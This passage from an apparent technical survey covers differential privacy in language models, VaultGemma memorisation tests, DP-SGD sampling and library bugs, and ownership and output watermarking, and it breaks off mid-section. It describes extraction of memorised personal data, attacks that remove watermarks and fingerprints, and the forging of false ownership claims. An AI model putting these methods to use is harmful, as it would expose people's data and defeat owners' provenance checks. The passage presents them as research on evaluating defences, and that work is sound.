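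A model that has not learned a fact may state something false instead. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues tested this in September 2026 in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with six billion weights and no training data from after 2020, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 231 newer articles on science and 124 on AI. The model then wrote articles from their titles alone. A program split the text into claims, and a language model checked each one against the real article. The team ran the same test on VaultGemma and comparable models without training them further. The table shows the average percentage of claims that passed.

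| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| GPT-J fine-tuned, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| VaultGemma, ε = 2 | 43.2 | 39.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 | 27.7 | 39.1 |

Private fine-tuning gave lower scores than ordinary fine-tuning, and the differences were statistically significant except at ε = 16 on the AI articles. But the private models did about as well as GPT-J before fine-tuning. DP mostly stopped the model from learning new facts, and in a separate test it did not damage what the model already knew. VaultGemma's result on science is more worrying because it scored no better than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 is older than the articles and VaultGemma probably trained on them.

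Five graduate students also rated claims from 30 topics. Among the better articles, the source supported 54% of claims from the ordinary model and 32% from the model with ε = 16. The students' judgments of what counted as support often differed from the automatic checker's, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the private model was less accurate by both measures. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, would not have revealed the problem, because the private models often scored better on it than the ordinary one.

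Ramesh and colleagues attribute the errors to private models spreading probability over more possible next words. On new topics, the models also ranked the words differently, so wrong words could come out above right ones. The researchers also trained GPT-2 on invented facts to see how much repetition it needed. Without noise, it learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in total, and at ε = 13 or less it did not learn the fact even then. These thresholds can't hold for private training in general, since VaultGemma has a much stricter ε and still answers some trivia questions, probably because of its enormous batches. Ramesh and colleagues did not try training models to admit when they don't know something, which might turn some of the false statements into harmless non-answers.

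### Uneven losses

DP-SGD can reduce accuracy more for a minority than for everyone else. If 990 examples in a batch come from one group and 10 from another, the smaller group's clipped gradients add up to a length of at most 10, but the noise is no smaller for that group. Clipping makes this worse because it shortens long gradients the most, and these tend to come from examples the model handles badly, which often include rare kinds. In the four-example step above, clipping removed four-fifths of the unusual example's gradient and nothing from the others.

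Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019 that DP-SGD reduced accuracy most for classes and groups with few examples. But in 2023 Berrada and colleagues at Google DeepMind privately fine-tuned medical image classifiers pretrained on public images, and found accuracy gaps between demographic groups no larger than those in non-private classifiers. Because the effect varies, a developer has to measure accuracy for each group, which may be awkward if the records that would show the gap are the ones that need protecting.

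### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Most developers who want DP take a model already trained on public data and use DP-SGD only to fine-tune it on their private records. Because the model has already learned the language, it has much less to learn during the noisy part of training. *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) reports that earlier work fine-tuned models such as BERT and GPT-2 this way with only modest losses in performance.

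DP-SGD doesn't always work well. Jiang and colleagues tried it for preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers where a person has marked the better one. At ε = 16, the three-billion-weight model favoured the better answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing. They concluded that DP-SGD is unsuitable for this job. However, they used batches of 64 and did not tune the settings for each method. With three billion weights and so few examples per batch, the noise would be hundreds of times larger than the signal, so the poor result may be due more to the small batches than to DP-SGD itself.

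Their alternative hides only which answer a person preferred, not the text of the prompt or the answers, which they assume is not secret. Randomly rescaling each example's loss is then enough, without clipping. At ε = 1 the same model reached 63.6%, against 64.8% without privacy, and the method worked on models with up to 32 billion weights. It suits paid raters who compare answers to public prompts, but would not suit patients whose own messages are the prompts.

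Critics object to calling a fine-tuned model private when its original training was not. According to the VaultGemma technical report, such a model may have memorised personal details from the web before private fine-tuning began. Fine-tuning does not erase them, and anyone who can download the weights can look for them. Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, question whether text scraped from the web should count as public, and warn that the label "private" could erode trust in DP. They also object that the largest pretrained models don't fit on a user's own device, so people have to send their data to a company to use one. Finally, they suspect that the good results are partly an artefact of the benchmarks, because sensitive data may look nothing like the web. Ramesh and colleagues' results fit this suspicion.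 Private fine-tuning kept some of its benefit on science, where many of the concepts were probably in GPT-J's pretraining data, and almost none on AI products that were new to the model.

How much the main objection matters depends on whom the developer wants to protect. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient notes owes its patients protection, and private fine-tuning can provide it however the original developer trained the model. Private fine-tuning does not protect people whose details were in the web text used for the original training. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a talk on Google's tools for private fine-tuning, Sinha (2026) describes the aim as protecting a specific fine-tuning dataset from extraction.

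## Differential privacy in working systems: choosing, coding and checking the guarantee

The limits that ε and δ set apply to one record, so a developer has to decide what counts as a record, known as the privacy unit. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) gives examples including a person, a household, a single event and everything one user does in a day. If the unit is a user's day and ε = 1, an observer can learn little about what someone did on any one day. But a habit that shows up every day for a year affects 365 records, and in the worst case the daily values add up to ε = 365, which is too high to give meaningful protection.

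*We Need a Standard* (2025) asked experts what a privacy label for DP systems should disclose. They agreed most on the privacy unit. Six thought it very important to tell the general public about the unit, compared with four for ε.

### What VaultGemma protects

VaultGemma's privacy unit is a 1,024-token sequence. Google's software split long documents into several sequences and packed short documents together, so one document may fill many records. The training mixture could also include the same document up to seven times, and the *VaultGemma* technical report counts repeated sequences as separate records. For seven copies of a sequence, the group privacy rule multiplies ε by seven, from 2 to 14. Since e^14 is about 1.2 million, an observer could become practically certain that the text was in the data without violating that guarantee. A phone number that appears on a hundred web pages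 has even less protection. Google accepts in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that protecting whole users is better where a developer can tell whose data is whose, but that is rarely possible with text from the web.

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation with about a million training samples. It gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never did, even when Google allowed for small differences, while every ordinary Gemma model showed detectable memorisation.

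Diwan, Wang and Alabi got a different result in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026). They ran a similar test on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public text dataset. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for an ordinary Llama model of about the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which is twice as large. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. It once completed a cryptographic hash, a string of random-looking characters that no model could plausibly guess.

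The two results are compatible. Finding nothing in a million samples suggests that the model has memorised fewer than about 3 sequences in a million. But the dataset held roughly 13 billion sequences, so even that rate would allow for nearly 40,000 memorised sequences. The most likely candidates are the much-copied passages that Diwan and colleagues picked. Google has not published the training data, so nobody outside the company knows how many copies of each passage VaultGemma saw.

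In a second experiment, Diwan and colleagues sent the model 200 short prompts containing ten common first names, such as the start of a sentence that would give Sarah's email address. Two responses (1%) contained personal information that the team could confirm on the public web. One gave an employee's name, employer and an email address that exists. The team says this is "not calibrated evidence of memorization", because they could not search the training data. A model might also produce a real address by combining a common name with a large employer's usual format. Running the same prompts on a model not trained on the relevant pages would help show whether the address was memorized or constructed this way.

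Neither experiment shows a breach of the guarantee. To show one, somebody would have to train many models with and without a particular sequence and find a bigger difference between them than ε = 2 allows. Even if VaultGemma memorised the two people's details, those details were public and may have been in many sequences. The experiments do show that the guarantee is of little use to someone whose details are on many web pages.

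### Sampling in the proof and in the code

The usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD assumes Poisson sampling, in which every record has the same small chance of entering each batch, independently of the others. With 100 batches and a 1% chance each time, a record has about a 37% chance of missing all of them, but it may also appear in several. An observer doesn't know which batches, if any, include the record. This uncertainty helps to hide the record, so the developer can add less noise.

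A lot of code instead shuffles the dataset and splits it into equal batches, so that every record appears exactly once per pass. This avoids fetching records at random from a huge dataset, and software for graphics processors works best with fixed-size batches. However, shuffling is much harder to analyse, and developers who use it often report the ε for Poisson sampling. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed that the two methods can give substantially different guarantees. Shuffling seems to have remained common, since *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026) still treats it as the method that practical implementations use.

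Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, measured the difference with an audit, which is a simulated attack. The auditor runs the training many times, sometimes with a chosen record and sometimes without it, and an attacker guesses which from the results. If the guarantee holds, then for any attacker:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Suppose the attacker detects the record in 30% of the runs that used it and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Ignoring δ, ε must be at least ln 30, or about 3.4, so a developer who claimed ε = 1 was wrong. A failed attack is much weaker evidence, because a better one might succeed.

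Annamalai and colleagues simulated 101 combinations of settings from two papers on private image classifiers and language models. In two-thirds of them, shuffling leaked substantially more than the Poisson calculation allows. In the worst case, a claimed ε of 3 was really at least 12.73. That difference raises the limit on the shift in an observer's odds from a factor of 20 to more than 300,000.

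These simulations used a simplified version of DP-SGD and gave the attacker control over every gradient. When the team trained small classifiers and let the attacker choose only the target record's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the claimed value. When the attacker could also insert one gradient per batch, the measured ε was 3.46 with batches of 100 examples and 0.96 with batches of 1,000, against a claimed value of 1. A DP guarantee has to hold against every attacker, so the published values were wrong, but an ordinary attacker may find the extra leakage hard to exploit.

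A worse shuffling mistake is to form the batches first and then shuffle only their order, so that each batch always contains the same consecutive records. Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of 1.00 when this was done, against a claimed 0.1. They found the pattern in 290 public code files, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled first, although these files were for ordinary, non-private training.

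Google had the same problem with VaultGemma. It first used uniform batches, then switched to Poisson sampling, padding batches that were too small and trimming those that were too large. Padding made up less than 2% of each batch, and the data loaded about as fast as before. The method came from *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024), which stated that no earlier private training on a massive dataset was known to have used Poisson sampling. At VaultGemma's scale, then, correct sampling takes engineering work but very little extra computation.

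### Bugs in the libraries

Even with the right sampling, the noise has to match the sensitivity, which is the most that one record can change a result. Computer arithmetic can make the sensitivity much larger than it is on paper. For example, with 32-bit integers, adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 typically gives −2,147,483,648, so a record worth 1 can change a total by more than four billion, and noise meant to hide a change of 1 would not hide that. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (2022) reported that essentially all DP libraries added too little noise because of arithmetic problems, and showed that attackers could exploit this to extract information about individuals. Rounding errors in the random noise can also leak information. *Lessons Learned* (2022) urged the developers of Opacus and TensorFlow Privacy, two libraries for DP-SGD, to add protection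 against such faults.

Other bugs are ordinary programming mistakes. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that looks for them without thousands of training runs. It runs a program on one dataset and records the output of every step that adds noise. It then runs the program on a dataset that differs by one record, using the same random numbers and replaying the recorded outputs. Everything outside the noise steps should be identical, so any difference means private data has leaked into code that should not depend on it. The tool also compares the inputs to each noise step between the two runs. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the program adds too little noise.

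The team audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 privacy violations:

- SmartNoise removed extreme values from the data and then computed its result from the original data, so a single outlier could have an unlimited effect.
- Synthcity added no noise at all under one choice of settings.
- MOSTLY AI's engine could run two noisy calculations on the same column but charge the privacy budget for only one, so the true ε was twice the reported value.
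- Opacus used the exact size of the dataset to scale its updates, although the size is private under the definition of DP it assumes. Someone had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier.

The Opacus leak matters mainly for small datasets, where one record changes the size noticeably. Cebere and colleagues found no violations in TensorFlow Privacy or JAX-Privacy, but they point out that this result covers only the datasets and code paths they tested. They also stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. They tested the libraries with infinite and "not a number" (NaN) values as well. NaNs often get past clipping because any comparison with them is false. Only Google's general DP library handled both kinds of value consistently.

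### The main tools and their users

Opacus works with PyTorch, TensorFlow Privacy with TensorFlow, and JAX-Privacy with JAX, so the choice depends largely on which software a developer already uses. In Opacus, one function converts an ordinary training setup into a private one. *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* (Balle and McKenna, 2025) announced JAX-Privacy 1.0, the newest of the three, in November 2025. It has separate components for clipping, noise, batch selection, privacy accounting and auditing, and can spread a large model over many processors. To audit a model, the developer adds known records, called canaries, to the data and measures how visible they are at each training step. Google used the library's clipping and noise components for VaultGemma. Balle and McKenna, who work at Google, say developers can fine-tune a large model privately with a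 few lines of code.

Usability studies have mostly tested tools for computing private statistics, so they are only indirect evidence about these training libraries. Ngong, Stenger and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Usability of Differential Privacy Tools with Data Practitioners*, compared four Python tools in a study of 24 US practitioners. Tumult Labs, which makes one of the tools, reported in its own summary of the study that 83% of the participants using its tool completed three tasks within an hour, although none had used it before. That is five of six people if the participants were split evenly among the tools.

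In *I inherently just trust that it works* (2024), Song, Sarathy and colleagues interviewed five library developers and watched 17 data analysts use OpenDP and Diffprivlib. Diffprivlib copies the style of popular data-science libraries, while OpenDP makes users build an analysis from approved parts. Neither library did much to correct users' misunderstandings of DP, especially among people with little experience of it. The study recommends clearer error messages and more information about accuracy, which analysts care about more directly than ε.

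Designing a privacy library to work like an ordinary one can make privacy errors more likely. Diffprivlib's logistic regression infers the list of possible classes from the data, as an ordinary library would. Cebere and colleagues flagged this as a violation of differential privacy, because if a class has only one member, its appearance in the list reveals that this person is in the data. They advise developers to use restrictive frameworks such as OpenDP where possible, but admit that moving an existing system to one often means rewriting much of it.

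### Google's keyboard

Nanayakkara and colleagues catalogued 21 real deployments of differential privacy and cited a survey that found at least 42. The deployments include statistics from the US Census Bureau and the Wikimedia Foundation, and trained models. Details are scattered across papers, blog posts and talks, so it is hard for newcomers to find out what others chose. Practitioners whom the team asked to plan a new deployment based their choices on similar earlier ones.

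The best-documented case for trained models is Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Google trains its language models by federated learning, in which many devices contribute to a shared model without giving the company readable copies of their data. In the original system, each phone computed an update from its own text and sent it to the server. A phone took part only when it was charging, on Wi-Fi and otherwise available, so Google could not sample users at random as DP-SGD requires. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) explains that the company therefore chose DP-FTRL, whose guarantee does not depend on random sampling. DP-FTRL limits how often each device contributes and adds noise that is correlated between rounds, so some of it cancels out.

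In February 2022, Google deployed the first model with a formal DP guarantee, which predicted the next word for Spanish users of its keyboard, Gboard. By 2023, all new language models for Gboard's production features had to use DP, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023). The guarantee is defined per user, so it covers everything a person contributes to training.

Google states these guarantees in zCDP, a related measure of privacy loss with a single budget, ρ. A standard formula converts it to an upper limit on ε:

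ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ))

| Gboard model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, 2022 | 0.81 | 9.4 |
| English, earlier production model | 0.641 | 8.3 |
| English, new system, 2026 | 0.215 | 4.7 |

These values look weaker than VaultGemma's ε of 2, but they protect all of a user's data rather than a single sequence. If one person's writing filled ten of VaultGemma's sequences, the simple group-privacy rule would give that person an ε of 20. Easier tasks allow much smaller values. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports ε = 0.315 for finding new words that many Americans type.

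*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the new system, in which phones upload encrypted text instead of updates. The server can decrypt the text only inside trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off areas of a processor that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. The decryption keys go only to programs listed in a public log, so outsiders can check which code will process the data and whether it adds the right noise, without relying on Google's word. But users' text now leaves the phone, and its safety depends on hardware that the paper acknowledges has known security limitations.

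Collecting the data first also reduces the noise needed for a given privacy guarantee. The new English model had 11.8 million uploads. Training for 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices per round takes 32.5 million contributions, so no device had to contribute more than three times. In the old system, a device could contribute up to eight times, because the server had to use whichever phones were available. For the same guarantee (ρ = 0.232), the old system would have needed 85% more noise.

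Google compared models from the new system with those from the old one in a live test with 3.5 million devices per group. The best new model had a third of the old model's ρ, though ε fell by less than half, and users typed about as fast and corrected about as many suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. For Japanese, the new system collected data from 17.8 million devices in about six days, compared with 8.5 million in 38 days for the old one.

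So far Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size. Daly and colleagues expect that much larger models will need graphics processors inside the protected environments. Few other organisations have as many users as Google. A company with 100,000 users that followed the English model's schedule would need about 325 contributions from each user, and would have to add far more noise to give them the same protection.

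## Watermarks that show who owns a model

The defences discussed so far protect a model's answers or its training data. An ownership watermark is meant to help the owner recognise a stolen model, whether the thief copied the weights or trained another model to imitate it.

### Signatures in the weights and secret triggers

One way to watermark a model is to write a signature into its weights. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version by Uchida that stores each bit as the sign of a sum. The owner averages the filters in one layer, multiplies the averages by secret random numbers and adds the results. A negative sum counts as 0 and any other sum as 1. If the averages are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 and the secret numbers are 1, 2 and −1, the sum is −0.4, so the bit is 0. To store a 1 instead, the owner adds a term to the training loss so that training adjusts the weights until the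 sum is positive.

Checking this signature requires the suspect model's weights, which a thief who only offers the model over the internet will not hand over. In the other main design, the model memorises unusual records, called triggers, so the owner can check for the mark through ordinary queries. In a version by Adi, the owner fine-tunes the model on triggers that are abstract images unrelated to its task, each with a random label. With a language model, the triggers are secret prompts with planted answers.

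A variant called DAWN works while the model is in use, giving wrong answers to a small share of customers' queries. An imitation trained on the answers learns the mistakes, but honest customers also get some of the wrong answers.

A fingerprint, by contrast, uses traits that the model already has. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes *TRAP*, a method that searches for a string of text that makes one language model give a chosen answer while other models answer at random. *SELF* (2025) computes a fingerprint from the weights. Fingerprinting leaves the model unchanged, so it cannot reduce accuracy, and it works for models already in circulation. Many papers on language models, however, also call planted marks fingerprints.

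### How many matches are enough

An unrelated model will match some triggers by luck. If it matches each one with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of at least *k* matches out of *n* is:

P(at least k) = sum over i from k to n of C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* triggers out of *n*. For a classifier with ten classes and randomly chosen labels, *q* is about 0.1. With 100 triggers, the chances are:

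| Matches out of 100 | Chance that an unrelated model does at least as well |
|---|---|
| 10 | 55% |
| 16 | 4.0% |
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 28 | about 1 in 3 million |

An owner who accepts a 5% risk of accusing an innocent developer would set the threshold at 16. At that threshold, checking 1,000 unrelated models would produce about 40 false alarms, which is too many for a wide search. A threshold of 28 nearly eliminates false alarms and should still catch most direct copies. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier still matched at least 48% of Adi's triggers after fine-tuning, while independent models matched at most 10%.

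This calculation works less well for other schemes. Lukas and colleagues found that the papers they surveyed gave no method for setting a threshold, so they estimated one for each scheme from 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 models and 20 unmarked ImageNet models. At a 5% risk of false accusation, the CIFAR-10 thresholds ranged from about 5% to 62% of the mark. One scheme uses slightly altered images with their *correct* labels as triggers, so an unrelated model could get many of them right if its developer used adversarial training. An owner therefore needs a separate threshold for each scheme and dataset, and a court would have to trust whoever calculated it.

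### Planting the mark takes little

Most of the watermarking schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested reduced clean accuracy by about one percentage point, but the worst reduced it by more than three points on ImageNet. Embedding a watermark added roughly 9% to 20% to the training time on CIFAR-10, where training took an hour. On ImageNet, where training took 100 hours, the slowest scheme added less than 2%.

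Language models can also lose quality when an owner changes their weights to plant marks, especially if there are many. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) lists harmlessness, meaning that the mark doesn't degrade the model, among the standard criteria for a good scheme, and designers routinely test for it. Neither the added computation nor the lost accuracy seems large enough to explain why ownership watermarks are so rare.

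### Whether the mark survives

A thief may fine-tune a stolen model for a new task, prune it by deleting less useful weights, or compress it by storing the weights less precisely. Any of these changes could weaken a watermark, even if the thief does not know it is there. A thief who suspects a watermark can also try to remove it.

In 2021, Lukas and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of watermark robustness, testing 11 schemes for image classifiers against a large set of attacks. The designers of all 11 had claimed they were robust. An attack succeeded if it pushed the mark below the detection threshold while lowering the copy's accuracy by no more than five points. None of the schemes withstood every attack. Removing the marks lowered accuracy by less than one point on CIFAR-10 and by at most about three on ImageNet. No single attack removed every mark, but combinations of attacks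 did. The designers had mostly tested their schemes against only a few attacks, so their claims of robustness had little support.

Work on language models has been similar. *iSeal* (2025) encrypts its planted mark so that only someone with the key can trigger it, and reports that the mark survives fine-tuning about as well as an earlier scheme's. In *SELF*, the fingerprint of a Llama 2 model stayed close to the original even after fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's performance. These tests cover fairly ordinary changes, but a thief who runs the stolen model also controls its inputs and outputs.

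Nasery and colleagues assumed that the thief had this control and knew how each scheme worked, but not its secret queries. They attacked ten schemes, most of which used planted marks. All of the owner's checks failed for eight schemes, and 94% and 65% failed for the other two. The models remained nearly as useful to ordinary customers. Many schemes could be detected from their oddly worded queries or the model's unusually confident answers, and many required the suspect model to repeat an exact phrase. An owner can accept looser matches, which are harder for a thief to avoid, but then a model that wasn't stolen is more likely to match by accident.

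A newer scheme, *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), plants a pattern of meaning across a subject area instead of a fixed phrase. It detected the mark in all 57 tests, which covered three models and 19 conditions, including deliberate attacks. The mark can also survive distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the marked model's answers, whereas trigger marks have usually failed to carry over to imitations. The training data did not have to include any of the secret queries, as long as some of it touched on the marked subject.

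The evidence on false positives is much weaker. The method flagged none of three unmarked base models, but a method that wrongly flagged 60% of such models would still get this result about 6% of the time. Earlier schemes also did well in their designers' own tests, so the detection results need confirmation from attackers who try to defeat this method.

### False claims of ownership

The probabilities in the table above assume that the owner chose the triggers honestly. A dishonest accuser can choose images that unrelated models are likely to get wrong in the same way. Adversarial examples make this possible, because an example that fools several models will often fool another.

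Liu and colleagues tested this under strict rules. The accuser had to register the triggers before the victim's model existed, using a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record that nobody can alter later. A judge would then check the record's date and test both models. The accuser's triggers were altered images that fooled a set of models it had built itself.

On CIFAR-10, a victim's model with a different design and different training data matched 94.3% of the false triggers, while the strictest threshold for Adi's scheme was 48%. Amazon's Rekognition service, which analyses faces, matched 68.4%, against a strictest threshold of 59%, although the team knew nothing about its design or training data. At a moderate threshold, the false claims succeeded against all six schemes in the study, including two fingerprinting schemes. Preparing the triggers took less than 20 minutes, plus the time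 to train the home-made models.

Each remedy brings back a barrier to deployment that the watermark itself had avoided. A judge could generate the triggers, but then everyone who watermarks a model would have to involve the judge before releasing it, even if no dispute ever arose. The judge could instead train several independent models and reject any triggers that match all of them, but this takes much more computation. Developers could protect themselves with adversarial training, which also requires extra computation. In one test, it cut false matches from 94.3% to 32.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. The remaining 32.5% would still have exceeded the moderate threshold of 29% for Adi's scheme.

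*FIT-Print* (2025) confirms that existing fingerprints are open to false claims and proposes tying each fingerprint to a specific signature chosen in advance. *Agentic Copyright Watermarking against Adversarial Evidence Forgery with Purification-Agnostic Curriculum Proxy Learning* (2024) relies on a verifier that issues standardised triggers and settles disputes. But someone would have to run that service, and owners, suspects and courts would all have to trust it. In 2023 Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a registered timestamp. Without a timestamp, an accuser can study the victim's model before building false triggers for it, which makes them much easier to build.

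The field also lacks standard measures of how watermarking schemes perform under attack, according to Nasery and colleagues, so an owner cannot cite a certificate or a passing score.

### Courts and companies

There is no known public case of a court relying on a planted ownership mark, or of a company using one to prove theft. The closest court case is from China, and is described in National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025). Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had trained a model that turns selfies into animated characters, and accused a company called Yiruike of using it in a rival app. The court compared the two models directly and found their architecture and the data in their convolutional layers highly similar. Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences and lost under unfair-competition law. The court did not accept that copyright covered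 the model.

China Law & Practice's *In the News* (2025) describes the judgment as the first in China to protect a model's structure and parameters. The account in National Law Review mentions no watermark. Comparing the weights was enough, which suggests that an owner may not need a watermark if a court can be persuaded to examine the weights. The comparison would be harder if the thief had trained an imitation, because its weights need not resemble the original's.

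US federal courts would judge a planted mark by the criteria they apply to scientific evidence. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), which is about marks in generated text, lists these as testability, peer review, known error rates, standards and general acceptance. Researchers have tested ownership marks and published the results in peer-reviewed venues. Error rates are a bigger problem because they vary with the scheme and dataset, and the usual calculation fails if the accuser cheated.

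There is little public evidence of companies using such marks. In early 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called miqu online. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a "watermarked" copy of an old Mistral model. A different mark in each customer's copy could have identified the source of the leak, but Mensch did not say whether Mistral had traced it that way. He suggested that the poster consider giving credit and did not publicly demand the model's removal.

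A fingerprint had a clearer effect in another dispute that year. Nasery and colleagues recount that the developers of Llama3-V, a model for images and text, derived it from another team's model without giving credit. Outsiders compared the two models' responses, and after public scrutiny the developers withdrew Llama3-V without a court ruling.

### A mark as a deterrent or a lead

Supporters can answer that a mark doesn't have to prove theft by itself. Lukas and colleagues argue that theft is difficult to prevent, but that the prospect of detection is a powerful deterrent. Asokan's 2025 talk *Meta concerns in ML security/privacy* also presents ownership checks as a deterrent, but acknowledges that watermarks tend to lack robustness. A thief doesn't know the secret triggers, so can't easily tell whether an attempt to remove the mark worked. Removal can also take effort. On ImageNet, a thief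 who trained an imitation needed at least half a million images.

An owner could also use a mark to decide which models to investigate, and then seek access logs, training records or a court-ordered comparison of weights. An innocent developer could respond with records of how it trained its own model, so a false match would lead to an inquiry before any verdict. This is the most convincing use for today's marks, because it tolerates missed copies and occasional false alarms, and planting the mark takes little computation.

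The case for deterrence is weaker, because it depends on thieves expecting consequences, and there is no public record of a thief facing consequences because of a mark. Capable thieves can also read the research on removing marks. A mark is more likely to help catch someone careless, like the employee who leaked Mistral's model. The mark in that model did not deter the employee, who may not have known it was there. An owner who wants deterrence has to announce that the model carries a mark, while keeping the triggers secret.

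## Watermarks in what a model produces

An output watermark has to be present in a model's ordinary responses, because someone checking an essay or a photograph usually has only the finished work. This differs from an ownership watermark, which can stay hidden until the owner sends a secret query.

### Favouring some words

The best-known method for text comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. In a version with a secret key, the software takes these steps for each new token:

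1. It combines the previous token with the key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, δ.
4. The model picks the next token at random, using the adjusted scores.

With δ = 2, a green token becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to a red one. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises from 50% to 88%. The lists change with the preceding word, so after a different word the watermark may favour "overcast".

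The detector uses the key to rebuild the list at each position and counts the green tokens. It needs neither the model nor the prompt. A person writing without the key will hit the green list by luck about γ of the time, so the detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number of green ones. Chance alone would produce γT green tokens on average, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of random variation around that average.

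Suppose 130 of 200 tokens are green and γ is 0.5. Chance would produce about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z is about 4.2. Unmarked text scores this high roughly 11 times in a million, which is the rate at which a university using this threshold would wrongly flag honest essays.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues used a threshold of 4, which wrongly flags about 30 in every million unmarked texts. They generated about 500 marked texts of 200 tokens each. These averaged almost 160 green tokens, and the detector found 98.4% of the texts.

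The formula treats each token as an independent draw, which is wrong when a text repeats itself. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that names Barack Obama fifty times gets fifty green tokens from one random draw. A detector can avoid this error by counting each repeated pair once.

### Short, edited and predictable text

The length of the text matters a great deal. In the table, the share of green tokens stays at 65% and only the number of tokens changes. The formula is less accurate for the shortest texts.

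| Green tokens | z | False flags per million unmarked texts |
|---|---|---|
| 26 of 40 | 1.9 | 29,000 |
| 65 of 100 | 3.0 | 1,350 |
| 130 of 200 | 4.2 | 11 |
| 260 of 400 | 6.0 | 0.001 |

A fainter mark takes more text to detect. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of 57 green tokens out of 100, a score that about 8% of unmarked texts would reach. Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a stronger mark in a 36-token passage with 28 green tokens. Chance would produce 9, so a coincidence is practically impossible. But *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) points out that a high δ makes the text worse as well as the mark more robust.

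Each green list depends on the token before it, so replacing one token weakens the mark by randomizing the colour of both that token and the next. If a text has 160 green tokens out of 200 and someone without the key replaces 50 scattered tokens, about 100 positions are affected and the expected green count falls to 130, which is barely enough to detect. If the text had only 130 green tokens to begin with, the same editing would leave about 115, for a z of 2.1. Anthropic similarly warns that heavy editing or paraphrasing can make its own watermark undetectable.

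Predictable text is hard to mark at any length. "Barack" is almost always followed by "Obama", and a line of computer code may have only one correct continuation. The extra score for green tokens hardly affects such choices, so they leave almost no signal. A stricter rule that banned red tokens would mark such text, but it would sometimes stop the model from writing "Obama". Most of the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed were predictable, typically because the model was reproducing human writing it had memorised. It missed none of the 375 least predictable texts. *Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a different green-list scheme also has less statistical power on predictable text.

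### SynthID for text

Google DeepMind's method, SynthID-Text, changes how a model randomly chooses between words. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, explain that it changes only this sampling step, so the developer does not have to retrain the model. The detector does not need the model, and watermarking adds minimal delay. Anthropic, which uses a version of SynthID-Text, traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson.

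A simple scheme of this kind draws two candidate words from the model's usual probabilities and uses the key to choose between them. Suppose a common word has a probability of 90% and a rarer one 10%. If the key favours the rarer word, the scheme outputs it whenever either draw produces it, which happens 19% of the time. If the key favours the common word, the scheme outputs the rarer one only when both draws produce it, which happens 1% of the time. The table compares this with a green list that contains only one of the two words.

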